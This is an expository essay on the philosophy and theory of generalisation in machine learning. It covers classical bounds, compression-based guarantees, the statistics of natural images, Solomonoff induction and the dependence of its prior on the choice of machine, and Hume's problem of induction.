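In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why these results are a problem for classical statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of generalisation. The theory assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from the same source. It concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a function's error rate on new examples and on the training examples.

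### The classical guarantee

If someone picks a function before seeing the data, its error on a large dataset is probably close to its error on new data, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is probably accurate. But training picks a function because it did well on the data. The more functions there are to pick from, the more likely one of them did well by luck.

For a class of N functions and n training examples, a standard theorem takes this into account. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

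error on new examples ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and δ is 5 per cent. For a class of 1,000 functions, the last term is about 0.022, so the error on new examples is at most 2.2 percentage points above the training error. For a class of 2^1,000,000 functions, the last term is about 5.9, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

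Infinite classes need a different measure of size, which theorists call capacity. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row. No set of four points can be divided in all 16 ways, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. A class has a guarantee that holds for every source of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

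Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on suitably placed points.

A network that has learned random labels for ten classes gets about 90 per cent of new pictures wrong. If training could reach only a small class of functions, the error on the training pictures would have to be close to the error on new ones, so it would also be near 90 per cent, but it was near zero. So the functions that training can reach do not form a small class, even if they are only some of those the architecture can express.

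Classical theory also covers learners that choose from a large class of functions but accept some training errors in exchange for a simpler function. Networks that fit their training data perfectly don't do this. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, so even the best possible function disagrees with 10 per cent of new labels. A network that matches every training label then has zero training error but at least 10 per cent error on new data, however much data it gets. Theorems that guarantee the gap between these two errors shrinks to zero therefore can't apply to it.

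The theorems are still true, but the experiment showed that they do not explain why networks do well. They give conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to generalise, and a learner can do well without that guarantee.

### A preference among the functions that fit

Many researchers now attribute the results to a preference among the functions that fit the data perfectly. In 2021 Mikhail Belkin proposed that a learner should pick the smoothest of these functions. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias.

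The behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found is not peculiar to neural networks. Wilson's penalised polynomial of order 150 fits structured data with a reasonable curve, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. Wilson also repeated a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that can favour smooth functions. It fitted all the training labels even when some were wrong, and its accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

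A function can fit wrong labels and still predict well. Peter Bartlett and colleagues studied cases in which the learned function is the sum of a smooth part and a spiky part. The smooth part makes good predictions, while the spikes let the function pass through the noisy training points. New inputs rarely fall on a spike, so the spikes add little error.

The preference for simple functions may also explain why larger networks can do better. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that, as models grow, the error on new data often falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again. A larger class of functions contains all the functions in a smaller one, so the simplest function in it that fits the data is at least as simple as the simplest one in the smaller class.

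Wilson cites evidence that large networks can be simpler than smaller ones in one sense, because they can take less memory to store after training. He also cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that larger language models are more strongly biased toward sequences with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity.

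This explains how one learner can memorise noise and still generalise from real data, but only if simple functions tend to be right.

### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn think the new accounts leave this claim unsupported. Researchers often present the preference for simple functions as a case of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Classical theory supports a version of that advice in which simplicity means the low capacity of a whole class of functions. The new accounts concern the simplicity of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this to generalisation.

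A small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. In the earlier example of a clock with 19 hours, the class of 361 cubics gets the same guarantee as the class of 361 straight lines.

The simplicity of a function also depends on how one describes it. In the earlier model with weights w₁ and w₂, the smallest weights that fit the training example give an answer of 4 for the input (2, 1). If a developer writes the same weights as u₁² and u₂², the smallest values of u₁ and u₂ that fit give an answer of 2.5 for that input. A researcher who attributes a model's success to small parameters therefore also has to explain why a particular way of writing the model suits the problem.

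Sterkenburg and colleagues answer the objection that classical learners also rely on an unsupported assumption, since every learner needs an inductive bias. They argue that the classical guarantee on the gap between training error and error on new data holds whether or not the learner's class of functions contains a good one. If it contains none, the training error will probably be high, and the developer will notice. The developer gets no such warning with a network that can fit anything, because its training error is close to zero on both real and random labels.

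### Guarantees for functions that compress

Wilson presents a theorem that seems to supply what is missing. Before seeing the data, someone gives each function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof starts with a single function h. The probability that its training error is below its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). For each function, we choose ε so that this bound equals δ × P(h). Over all the functions, these bounds add up to at most δ, so the probability that any of the limits fails is at most δ.

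To reward simplicity, we can set P(h) to 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits needed to store the function in a code fixed in advance. Suppose a network fits 50,000 training examples perfectly and δ is 5 per cent. Leaving out a small correction for the code, the limits are:

| Size of the network after compression | Highest error on new examples |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bytes | 24 per cent |
| 10,000 bytes | 74 per cent |
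| 100,000 bytes | No guarantee |

Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this kind to show, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Bounds like this distinguish real labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all almost certainly can't be compressed much below that size. The formula then gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing.

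In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weights. They are right that the theorem doesn't depend on simplicity as such. If a developer gave the shortest codes to bizarre functions and one of them fitted the data, it would get the same guarantee. The guarantee holds because the function comes from a short list drawn up in advance, as in the classical reasoning about small classes.

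A developer can check whether a trained network compresses by compressing it. If the file is small and the training error is low, that is good evidence that the network will do well on new examples from the same source. The bound doesn't explain why a network that compresses to a small file can fit photographs with real labels. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to structure in real data, but where that structure comes from still needs explaining.

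### Is the physical world simple?

In *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick look to physics to explain why networks suit real data. They start from the number of functions a network might have to learn. A black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 in total, so there are 2²⁸⁹ such pictures. An arbitrary rule that sorts them into two kinds takes one bit per picture to specify, which is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, so no real network could store it.

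They argue that scientists rarely care about arbitrary rules. The formulas of physics typically involve only low powers of the variables, direct interactions between things that are close together, and symmetries. Counting coefficients for the same small picture shows how much these properties help, if each pixel can now take any shade of grey:

| Kind of function of 289 pixels | Coefficients to learn |
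|---|---|
| Any polynomial of order 2 | 42,195 |
| The same, but multiplying only adjacent pixels | 1,123 |
| The same, with equal coefficients everywhere in the picture | 5 |

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that facts about the world matter, but doubt that simple laws of motion are the right ones. Networks that recognise images may compute very complicated functions, and such laws don't explain what makes a picture of a dog different from a picture of a cat.

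Sterkenburg and colleagues find the general claim that the world is simple hard to believe without a restriction to some domain. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but this is an inference from the success and not an explanation of it. An explanation in terms of simplicity needs other evidence, and it has to specify the kind of simplicity. (Treating simplicity as a basic principle of reasoning is a separate proposal, about justification.)

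### Data that people have arranged

Part of the structure in the data may come from the people who collect it. Researchers decide which classes to use, which pictures to include, and how to standardise them. Batterman and Woodward note that the pictures in training sets are mostly unambiguous. Few show something halfway between a cat and a dog, so most lie far from the boundary the network has to find, which makes the task easier.

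Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the ways people gather and classify data tend to leave simple patterns in it, which a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can then find. They do not suggest that researchers put the patterns in by hand. An image network, for example, receives only the colour values of pixels and finds the useful patterns itself.

How much data selection explains this fit depends on the domain. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text with comparatively little selection, so most of the structure must come from the language itself. Even for photographs, careful selection would not help if pictures of cats had nothing in common.

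### The statistics of photographs

Batterman and Woodward propose a more local explanation, that current networks suit images because images have certain statistical properties. They begin with woodland photographs that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey state park in the 1990s.

The brightness of a photograph varies both gradually, between sky and ground, and rapidly, between one leaf and the next. Spatial frequency measures how rapid a variation is. Ruderman and Bialek found that the strength of the variation at frequency k was close to

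A / k^(2 − 0.19)

where A is a constant. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the strength by about 3.5, whatever the starting frequency. A relation of this form is called a power law, and it means that the photographs have no typical scale. When the researchers averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, which is like zooming out, the distribution of contrast kept the same shape. When Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, the 0.19 became only 0.20.

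Ruderman explained the power law with an imaginary picture made of cardboard shapes. Someone paints each shape a random shade of grey and drops it at a random place, so that shapes partly cover one another. Two pixels have the same shade if they belong to the same shape, and unrelated shades if they don't. The correlation between pixels a distance x apart is then

C(x) = C₀ × P(same shape at distance x)

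where C₀ is a constant. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so does the correlation. Real objects resemble the cardboard shapes because their brightness usually changes little within their borders and jumps at the edges.

Levi and Oz found similar power laws in standard training sets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. But they could produce the same curve with artificial data that contained no objects and was drawn from correlated bell curves, so the power law reflects only how pairs of pixels vary together. It also can't explain the difference between real and random labels, because relabelling the images doesn't change their pixels.

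### Correlations among three or more pixels

Batterman and Woodward argue that to distinguish cats from dogs, a network needs higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels at once. Suppose, for example, that pictures have three pixels, each 0 or 1. Class A contains 000, 011, 101 and 110, and class B contains 111, 100, 010 and 001. In both classes, each pixel is 1 half the time, and any two pixels are both 1 a quarter of the time. But all three are 1 in a quarter of class B and never in class A, so only a statistic that involves all three pixels can separate the classes.

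They and the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch measured how often two or three pixels at fixed distances apart were all white in pictures of handwritten digits. Plots based on three pixels differed more clearly between digits, such as fours and sevens, than plots based on two. This comparison was made by eye, so it suggests that higher-order correlations carry useful information but doesn't establish how much.

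To show that networks use this information, Batterman and Woodward cite experiments in which Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on artificial versions of CIFAR. All the versions matched the averages and pairwise correlations of the real pictures, and some also matched higher-order correlations. The results suggest that networks learn from averages and pairwise correlations first and from higher-order correlations later. Batterman and Woodward call these results somewhat preliminary.

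They also conjecture that gradient descent's preference for smooth functions suits images because brightness changes smoothly within objects. This overlooks the difference between two kinds of smoothness. A picture is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, whereas a network's function is smooth if it gives similar pictures similar outputs. The preference helps only if similar pictures should usually get the same label. This is generally true of photographs, but it doesn't follow from the pictures being smooth, because it depends on how labels relate to pictures.

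### Is data structure a restriction in disguise?

A referee suggested to Batterman and Woodward that they didn't need to appeal to data. If a network is biased toward functions that suit images, one can describe this bias as a restriction on the functions it can effectively learn, and the explanation is then about the network alone.

Batterman and Woodward accept that this redescription is sometimes possible, but argue that the data still plays a role. A network has the same inductive bias whether it trains on real or random labels, yet it generalises only from the real ones, so the difference must come from the data. They add that some helpful features of the data, such as the scarcity of ambiguous pictures, can vary while the set of learnable functions stays the same.

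The reply uses Woodward's own test for explanation by keeping the network fixed, changing the data and observing a different result. The same test shows that the network matters too. Mingard and colleagues kept the data fixed and made a network generalise much worse by changing the spread of its starting weights. The success of a bias therefore depends on a match between network and data, so explaining it requires describing both.

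If a network's bias helps with images because it matches their structure, the same bias should do worse on data without that structure. Batterman and Woodward give the example of tables, such as spreadsheets of customer records, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated. In the studies they cite, neural networks did worse on tables than methods based on decision trees.

### Tasks that suit ReLU networks less well

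Teney and colleagues' experiments with learned activation functions give a more detailed test. If a learned function clearly beats ReLU on some task, ReLU's bias was not the best one for that task.

For classifying images, the learned functions brought very little improvement. They helped more when the network had to return the class as a number. For CIFAR-10 this is an awkward task, because the numbering follows the alphabet and puts deer between cats and dogs. After rounding each output to the nearest class, the accuracies were:

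| Pictures | ReLU | Function learned for those pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.7 per cent | 79.7 per cent |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.9 per cent | 75.1 per cent |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 42.9 per cent | 54.1 per cent |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1 per cent | 22.6 per cent |

Both tasks used the same pictures, so the pictures' statistics alone can't determine which bias is best. An activation function that suited one set of pictures also didn't always suit another. The one learned for CIFAR-10 scored 57.6 per cent on handwritten digits, far below the ReLU.

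The difference was largest on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers on a clock, where the right answers form repeating patterns. ReLU networks averaged 19.9 per cent on new examples, while networks using a single activation function that was learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5 per cent.

On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. These functions let a network change its output abruptly, which may be necessary when, for example, Saturday differs sharply from Friday. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on some of them.

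A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong pattern. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of which predicted the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. A different activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, but they still did worse than networks trained on photographs alone.

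These experiments used small, fully connected networks. The program had also tuned each learned activation function to its task, whereas the ReLU is a general-purpose choice. The experiments therefore don't show that large modern models have the same weaknesses. Teney and colleagues accept that a preference for simplicity works well on average, but their results are evidence against the claim that it is the best bias for every real task.

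Sterkenburg and colleagues call this kind of local explanation a retreat because it gives up on a principle as general as those of classical theory. The retreat seems justified, since the no-free-lunch results rule out a bias that suits every possible problem. But a local explanation is most useful if researchers can use it to identify in advance which problems a network will suit, and Teney and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

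## Whether a universal prior removes the need for an unexplained bias

Explanations of generalisation that rely on the statistics of photographs or text cover only those domains. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction meant to work in any domain. Solomonoff induction starts from a universal prior, which gives some probability to every pattern a computer program could produce, and more to patterns with shorter programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that this prior can deal with any problem of inductive inference. If this is right, a learner might need only one bias, which would come from mathematics.

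### Programs as hypotheses

The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and each program that prints such a string is a hypothesis. Programs are also strings of 0s and 1s. A program that is n bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin n times. The weight of a string x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of another program. The probability that the next digit is 1 equals the weight of x followed by 1, divided by the weight of x.

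Suppose there were only three programs. One prints 1s forever and is 3 bits long, one alternates between 1 and 0 and is 5 bits long, and one prints four 1s and then only 0s and is 10 bits long. Their weights are 128/1,024, 32/1,024 and 1/1,024. After a single 1, all three fit the data, and the probability that another 1 follows is 129/161, or about 80 per cent. After four 1s, only the first and third still fit, and the probability of another 1 is 128/129, or about 99 per cent.

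Rathmanner and Hutter connect Solomonoff's method with two old principles. Epicurus advised people to keep every theory that fits the observations, while William of Occam advised them to keep only the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every theory that fits but gives the simplest the most weight.

### A limit on mistakes

Because M(x) is a sum, it is at least as large as any of its terms. If the 10-bit program prints the data, M(x) never falls below 1/1,024. The total logarithmic loss, −log₂ M(x), therefore never exceeds 10 bits, however long the data are. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, so it can make at most 10 such mistakes.

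For a random source, such as a biased coin, the program computes probabilities instead of printing the digits. No predictor can avoid all loss on such a source, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the method's average total loss exceeds the lowest possible average by at most about the length of the shortest program for the source.

These results assume that some program describes the source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this is itself an inductive assumption and is hard to evaluate. A related result does not need this assumption. On any string, the method's total loss exceeds that of any given predicting program by at most the program's length plus a constant. So even if nature is not computable, the method does nearly as well in the long run as any predicting program that people could write.

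### Why no computer can run it

To calculate M(x), a computer would have to determine which programs eventually print x. Some run forever without printing another digit, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have printed x so far, and this total rises towards M(x). But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can move up or down as the computer runs, and nobody can tell how close it is to the final value.

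A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Putnam showed this by constructing a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts.

Sterkenburg argues that anyone who used the method anyway would have to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If they follow a rule that a computer could follow, the result is an ordinary program, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If they don't, it is misleading to say that a computer can carry out the method.

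### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, or equivalently on the programming language. Solomonoff's method allows any universal machine, meaning one that can run every other machine's programs if it first receives an interpreter for them. If U and V are two universal machines, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a given machine, then

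K on U ≤ K on V + c

where c is the length of V's interpreter on U and does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem. With an interpreter of 10,000 bits, a string that needs a billion bits on V needs at most 0.001 per cent more on U. But the same 10,000 bits can change a string's weight by a factor of 2^10,000, and they can add 10,000 to the limit on mistakes.

In the earlier example of the 19-hour clock, this can reverse a prediction. The line and the cubic both fit the outputs 4, 8 and 11. Suppose that on an ordinary machine the shortest program for the line is 20 bits long and the shortest for the cubic is 40. The line then has about a million times the weight of the cubic.

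Suppose an engineer builds a machine that computes the cubic if a program begins with 0. If the program begins with 1, the machine runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is universal, because it can run every ordinary program with one extra bit. But the cubic now takes 1 bit and the line takes 21, so the prior gives the cubic about a million times the weight of the line. At the input 0, the ordinary machine's prior favours the answer 0, and the new machine's prior favours 9.

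One more observation could rule out the cubic, but the engineer could instead build in a function whose predictions fail only after a million observations. Müller (2010) gives a similar example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, using a string of a million random digits. The string's probability is about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine, but over one half on a machine that prints it whenever the program is a single 0.

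In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth argues that the usual defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Neth grants that priors based on different machines can lead to the same predictions in the long run, and that computers can approximate the method. But different computable approximations do not always converge, so a defender who relies on approximations can't also rely on convergence to make the choice of machine harmless.

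### Bad priors for agents that act

A predictor with a bad prior observes its errors, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that chooses actions may never discover its own. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines a universal prior with a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected reward.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI can press a left or a right button. Its prior assigns a probability of 10/11 to a world that behaves normally as long as AIXI presses the left button but never gives any reward again once AIXI presses the right one. The other 1/11 goes to the usual mixture of possible worlds. Pressing the right button is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If AIXI expects 0.2 from pressing the left button, it will keep pressing it, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every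 time.

Experience does not correct the agent, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while it presses the left button. Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior like this exists for any policy a computer can follow. An agent with such a prior keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward does not fall too close to zero.

Exploration reduces the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it currently considers each one, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. But Thompson sampling isn't part of the universal prior, so someone has to decide to add it.

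### The search for a natural machine

The machine with the cubic built in looks rigged, and Müller tried to formalize this impression. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs a full description of whatever is built into the rigged one.

He imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, a coin toss supplies the next bit of input, and the walk moves to the machine that the current one imitates after reading that bit. (If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one.) If the walk came to spend a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares could measure how natural the machines were.

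Müller proved that the walk never settles into such a pattern. One can construct an endless series of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. Suppose the chance of moving on is 3/4 at the first machine, 7/8 at the second, 15/16 at the third and so on. The chance of moving on every time is the product of these numbers, about 58 per cent, so the walk may well never come back.

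The method works for some limited sets of machines, but it can't single out one set as natural. If we swap the same two outputs in every machine in a set, say a million 0s and a particular string of a million random digits, the new machines imitate each other exactly as the old ones did, so the new set passes any test based on imitation that the old one passes. Müller describes the swap as renaming the things that the strings stand for, and argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will fail because of the same ambiguity. His argument is persuasive for attempts that use only mathematical relations between machines, but it leaves open whether facts about a particular learner could pick out a machine for that learner.

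### Information vantage points

Ebtekar and colleagues use such facts. They measure a program's length relative to everything the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point, and give up on absolute simplicity. For an AI program on a computer, this includes the files in storage, the installed software and whatever it can download.

Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. A program that prints it could contain the whole play or a compressed version of it. If the program has internet access, it could be a short command to download the play. For a reader who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. The same play is therefore more accessible from some vantage points than from others.

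Let q be the learner's information, and let M(x; q) be the weight of x when every program can look things up in q. Let p be the code of a rival predictor. Theorem 3 of their paper implies that

learner's loss − rival's loss ≤ log₂ (M(x; p, q) / M(x; q)) + c

The logarithm is the number of bits by which the learner's loss on x would fall if the learner had the rival's code. It measures how much information about the data that code adds to what is already in q. The constant c depends only on the basic machine.

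The proof is short. If the learner had the rival's code, it could run that code and do at least as well as the rival, apart from a constant. So the rival's lead over the learner is at most the improvement the learner would get from having the code. The logarithm measures this improvement.

Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses, and the learner has no information about them. It loses about 1,000 bits. A rival with the results written into its code loses almost nothing, which is consistent with Theorem 3 because the code contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. Now suppose a rival's code instead contains the results of 1,000 other tosses. A limit based only on the length of the code would let this rival lead by about 1,000 bits. Theorem 3 limits its lead to roughly the constant, because those results contain no information about the data.

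Another of their theorems implies that nobody can reliably create such information from nothing. If an engineer with the same vantage point writes 50 bits of new code to generate a rival, the rival's code contains, on average, at most about 50 bits of extra information about the data.

Theorem 3 applies only to the logarithmic loss. If the learner must answer 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of wrong answers, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the learner is wrong every time. On that sequence, at least one of two trivial programs, which always answer 0 and always answer 1 respectively, is right at least half the time.

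### Does the vantage point explain the bias?

A sceptic could say that choosing a vantage point just amounts to choosing a machine. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a finite store of information can be built into the machine instead, which turns their method into Solomonoff's original one on a different machine. For example, the machine with the cubic built in is much like an ordinary machine with the cubic at the start of its storage. Theorem 3 also holds for a learner with this storage, although the learner predicts 9 where most people would predict 0. If the line is right, the theorem guarantees only that the learner's total loss will not be much greater than that of someone who used the line.

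They answer that learners do not choose their vantage points. An AI system gets its files and software from an engineer, who got her own information from education, experience and evolution. They trace evolution's starting point to physics, which made some computations common among molecules before others. They also suggest that people could agree on a basic machine, chosen because it is accessible from physics, while each person's store of information supplies interpreters for the languages they prefer.

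This answers the question of origin well, because it replaces an arbitrary choice with a fact about the learner that has causes. If an AI system favours the line, we can trace this to the mathematics in its training text, and then to the people who wrote it. Müller's argument does not undermine this explanation, which does not require the machine to be natural for everyone.

The vantage point explains much less about why the learner succeeds. Ebtekar and colleagues object to explanations that say only that real data have low complexity, because these leave open what the complexity is relative to. But their own theorem compares the learner with its rivals, and they say they can't be sure the learner will predict accurately. If the world has no pattern that the learner can find, the learner and all its realistic rivals will predict badly.

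The learner's information doesn't completely determine its bias either, because the bias also depends on an objective. Suppose a learner has seen a long string of 0s and must predict the next digit. If it treats the 0s as the beginning of the data, the probability it gives to a 1 shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. If it treats the same 0s as stored information and starts afresh, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed amount. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first approach suits a learner whose objective is to minimise its loss over its whole life, and the second suits one whose objective is a guarantee for each new task.

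Sterkenburg wrote his chapter before this proposal appeared, but some of his criticisms are relevant to it. He argues that Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't depend on simplicity, because the method succeeds on every computable source by giving each one some positive weight, and any other set of positive weights would also work. Ebtekar and colleagues can reply that they want to limit the learner's loss relative to methods that people could really use, and that people are most likely to find short programs.

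Sterkenburg's criticism of approximations is harder to answer. Any approximation that a computer can run loses the universal prior's guarantee of success on all computable sources, so the guarantee can't be a reason to choose one approximation over another. A developer could argue that a particular machine or limit on computing time suits the task better, but he observes that such arguments look like ordinary arguments for an inductive bias. He recommends thinking hard about which bias a learning algorithm has and what kind of data it suits.

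### Do AI systems approximate universal induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate their ideal learner. They note that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and that small networks can represent small circuits. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, in principle, carry out any computation. Pre-trained language models also learn patterns from examples in their input, which some researchers compare to Bayesian inference.

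Ebtekar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Solomonoff induction, using data from random programs with a time limit. The network did well on new inputs. Because of the no-free-lunch theorems, Ebtekar and colleagues do not credit this to the training data alone, and they want researchers to test how much of such a bias architectures have before training.

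This evidence is preliminary, as they acknowledge. A small circuit is not the same as a short program, and nobody has shown that networks favour short programs in general. Mingard and colleagues found that random networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Sterkenburg accepts that this may be important, but doubts that it is useful to treat one compression method as a stand-in for a universal prior. The two can differ greatly. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor finds almost no pattern in them.

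He also warns that the claim can become empty. For any computer program, even one that ignores its data, one can design a universal machine and a time limit that make the program count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The claim is therefore informative about language models only if researchers specify the machine, and the information available to it, before looking at how the models behave.

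The claim could then be refuted. The ideal learner's loss exceeds that of any predicting program by at most about the program's length. Suppose a 1,000-bit program predicts some text with a loss 10,000 bits lower than a language model's. The model's loss is then at least about 9,000 bits higher than the ideal learner's. GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers suggests such a gap. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2, but that difference amounts to only about six bits of evidence, which an ideal learner would quickly overcome. Newer models may come closer to the ideal, but every real model has limited computing time, which the theory doesn't account for.

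If AI systems came close to the ideal, that would help explain why one kind of network can learn language, images and computer code. The network would never perform much worse than a specialised program for any of these, unless the program contained information that the network lacked. But closeness to the ideal would not explain why language, images and code have patterns that short programs can capture.

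The ideal learner could also help researchers find the cause of a mistake. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking whether the ideal learner would make the same mistake given the same information. If it would, the data is at fault, and a better algorithm would not help. Nobody can run the ideal learner, but a researcher might find a short program that learns from the same pictures and classifies birds correctly on any background. The ideal learner would then make few such mistakes, so the classifier's own bias would be at fault.

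## Where the justification of an inductive bias can stop

Relying on an inductive bias means expecting new cases to resemble old ones in some respect. In 1739 David Hume argued that nobody can give a good argument for this expectation. Anyone who tries to justify a learning system's bias eventually faces his argument.

### Hume's dilemma

Bread has nourished people in the past, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. As Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument, this inference depends on a principle of uniformity: cases we have not observed resemble those we have. An argument for the principle would have to be one of two kinds:

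- A deductive argument from reason alone can only establish claims that it would be contradictory to deny. There is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change and the next loaf will be poisonous, so an argument of this kind proves too little.
- An inductive argument could point out that nature has been uniform so far. But this supports a conclusion about the future only if the future resembles the past, which is the point at issue, so the argument is circular.

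Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of the deductive half of the dilemma. Logic cannot rule out the worlds in which a given learner does badly. The theorems do not address the inductive half.

The rules of probability are not enough to deduce even that the next loaf will probably be nourishing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) shows why in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Suppose someone draws three red balls and six white balls from an urn. If the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random between 0 and 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, and nobody puts the drawn balls back, it is 7/11. With this second urn, each red ball drawn makes the next one less likely to be red. Both calculations are valid, but they start from different beliefs about the urn.

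Hume did not want people to stop making inductive inferences. He thought they expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, which he considered a natural instinct. This explains where the expectation comes from, but leaves open what reason anyone has to trust it.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald judge many standard learning algorithms relative to a model, their term for the family of hypotheses that the user supplies. An algorithm is justified in this sense if it does about as well as possible with whatever model it is given. They think it is a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is justified independently of a model.

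Their most useful example is cross-validation, in a simplified form. A researcher has n labelled examples and m learning methods. She trains every method on half the examples, tests the results on the other half, and keeps the one that made the fewest errors. If all the examples come independently from the same source, then on average

error of the chosen method ≤ error of the best method + √(ln m / n)

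With 100 methods and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.021. Suppose the best method gets 10 per cent of new examples wrong on average, and the worst gets 40 per cent. Cross-validation then has an average error of at most 12.1 per cent. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst performer, has an average error of at least 37.9 per cent.

This is compatible with Wolpert's result that the two procedures do equally well on average over all possible functions. If there are two possible labels and many possible inputs, then for nearly all of those functions every method gets about half of the unseen cases wrong, so it hardly matters whether the researcher keeps the best method or the worst.

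The justification takes for granted the list of methods and the assumption that old and new examples come from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the second a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. A reviewer raised a related objection to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, that a procedure which favours past success has its own bias, whatever list it is given. They replied that this bias is provably good under the assumption about the source, and that assumption is part of how the researcher formulated the problem.

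Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply shows that cross-validation and its opposite are not equally justified, but they accept that it does not answer Hume, who questioned exactly the kind of assumption it relies on. A researcher asked why she chose her model will soon have to cite assumptions that did not come from machine learning, and justifying those is the original problem of induction.

This account fits neural networks less well, because it is hard to say which parts of a network's design are the model and which are the method. A developer can still use cross-validation to choose among several finished designs, but the guarantee covers only how her choice compares with the other designs she tested.

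### Facts about the domain

Hume's principle of uniformity is very vague. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which gives them no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, the philosopher Norton (2014) concludes that no universal principle or rule supports all inductive inferences, and that each inference is instead supported by a fact about its own subject.

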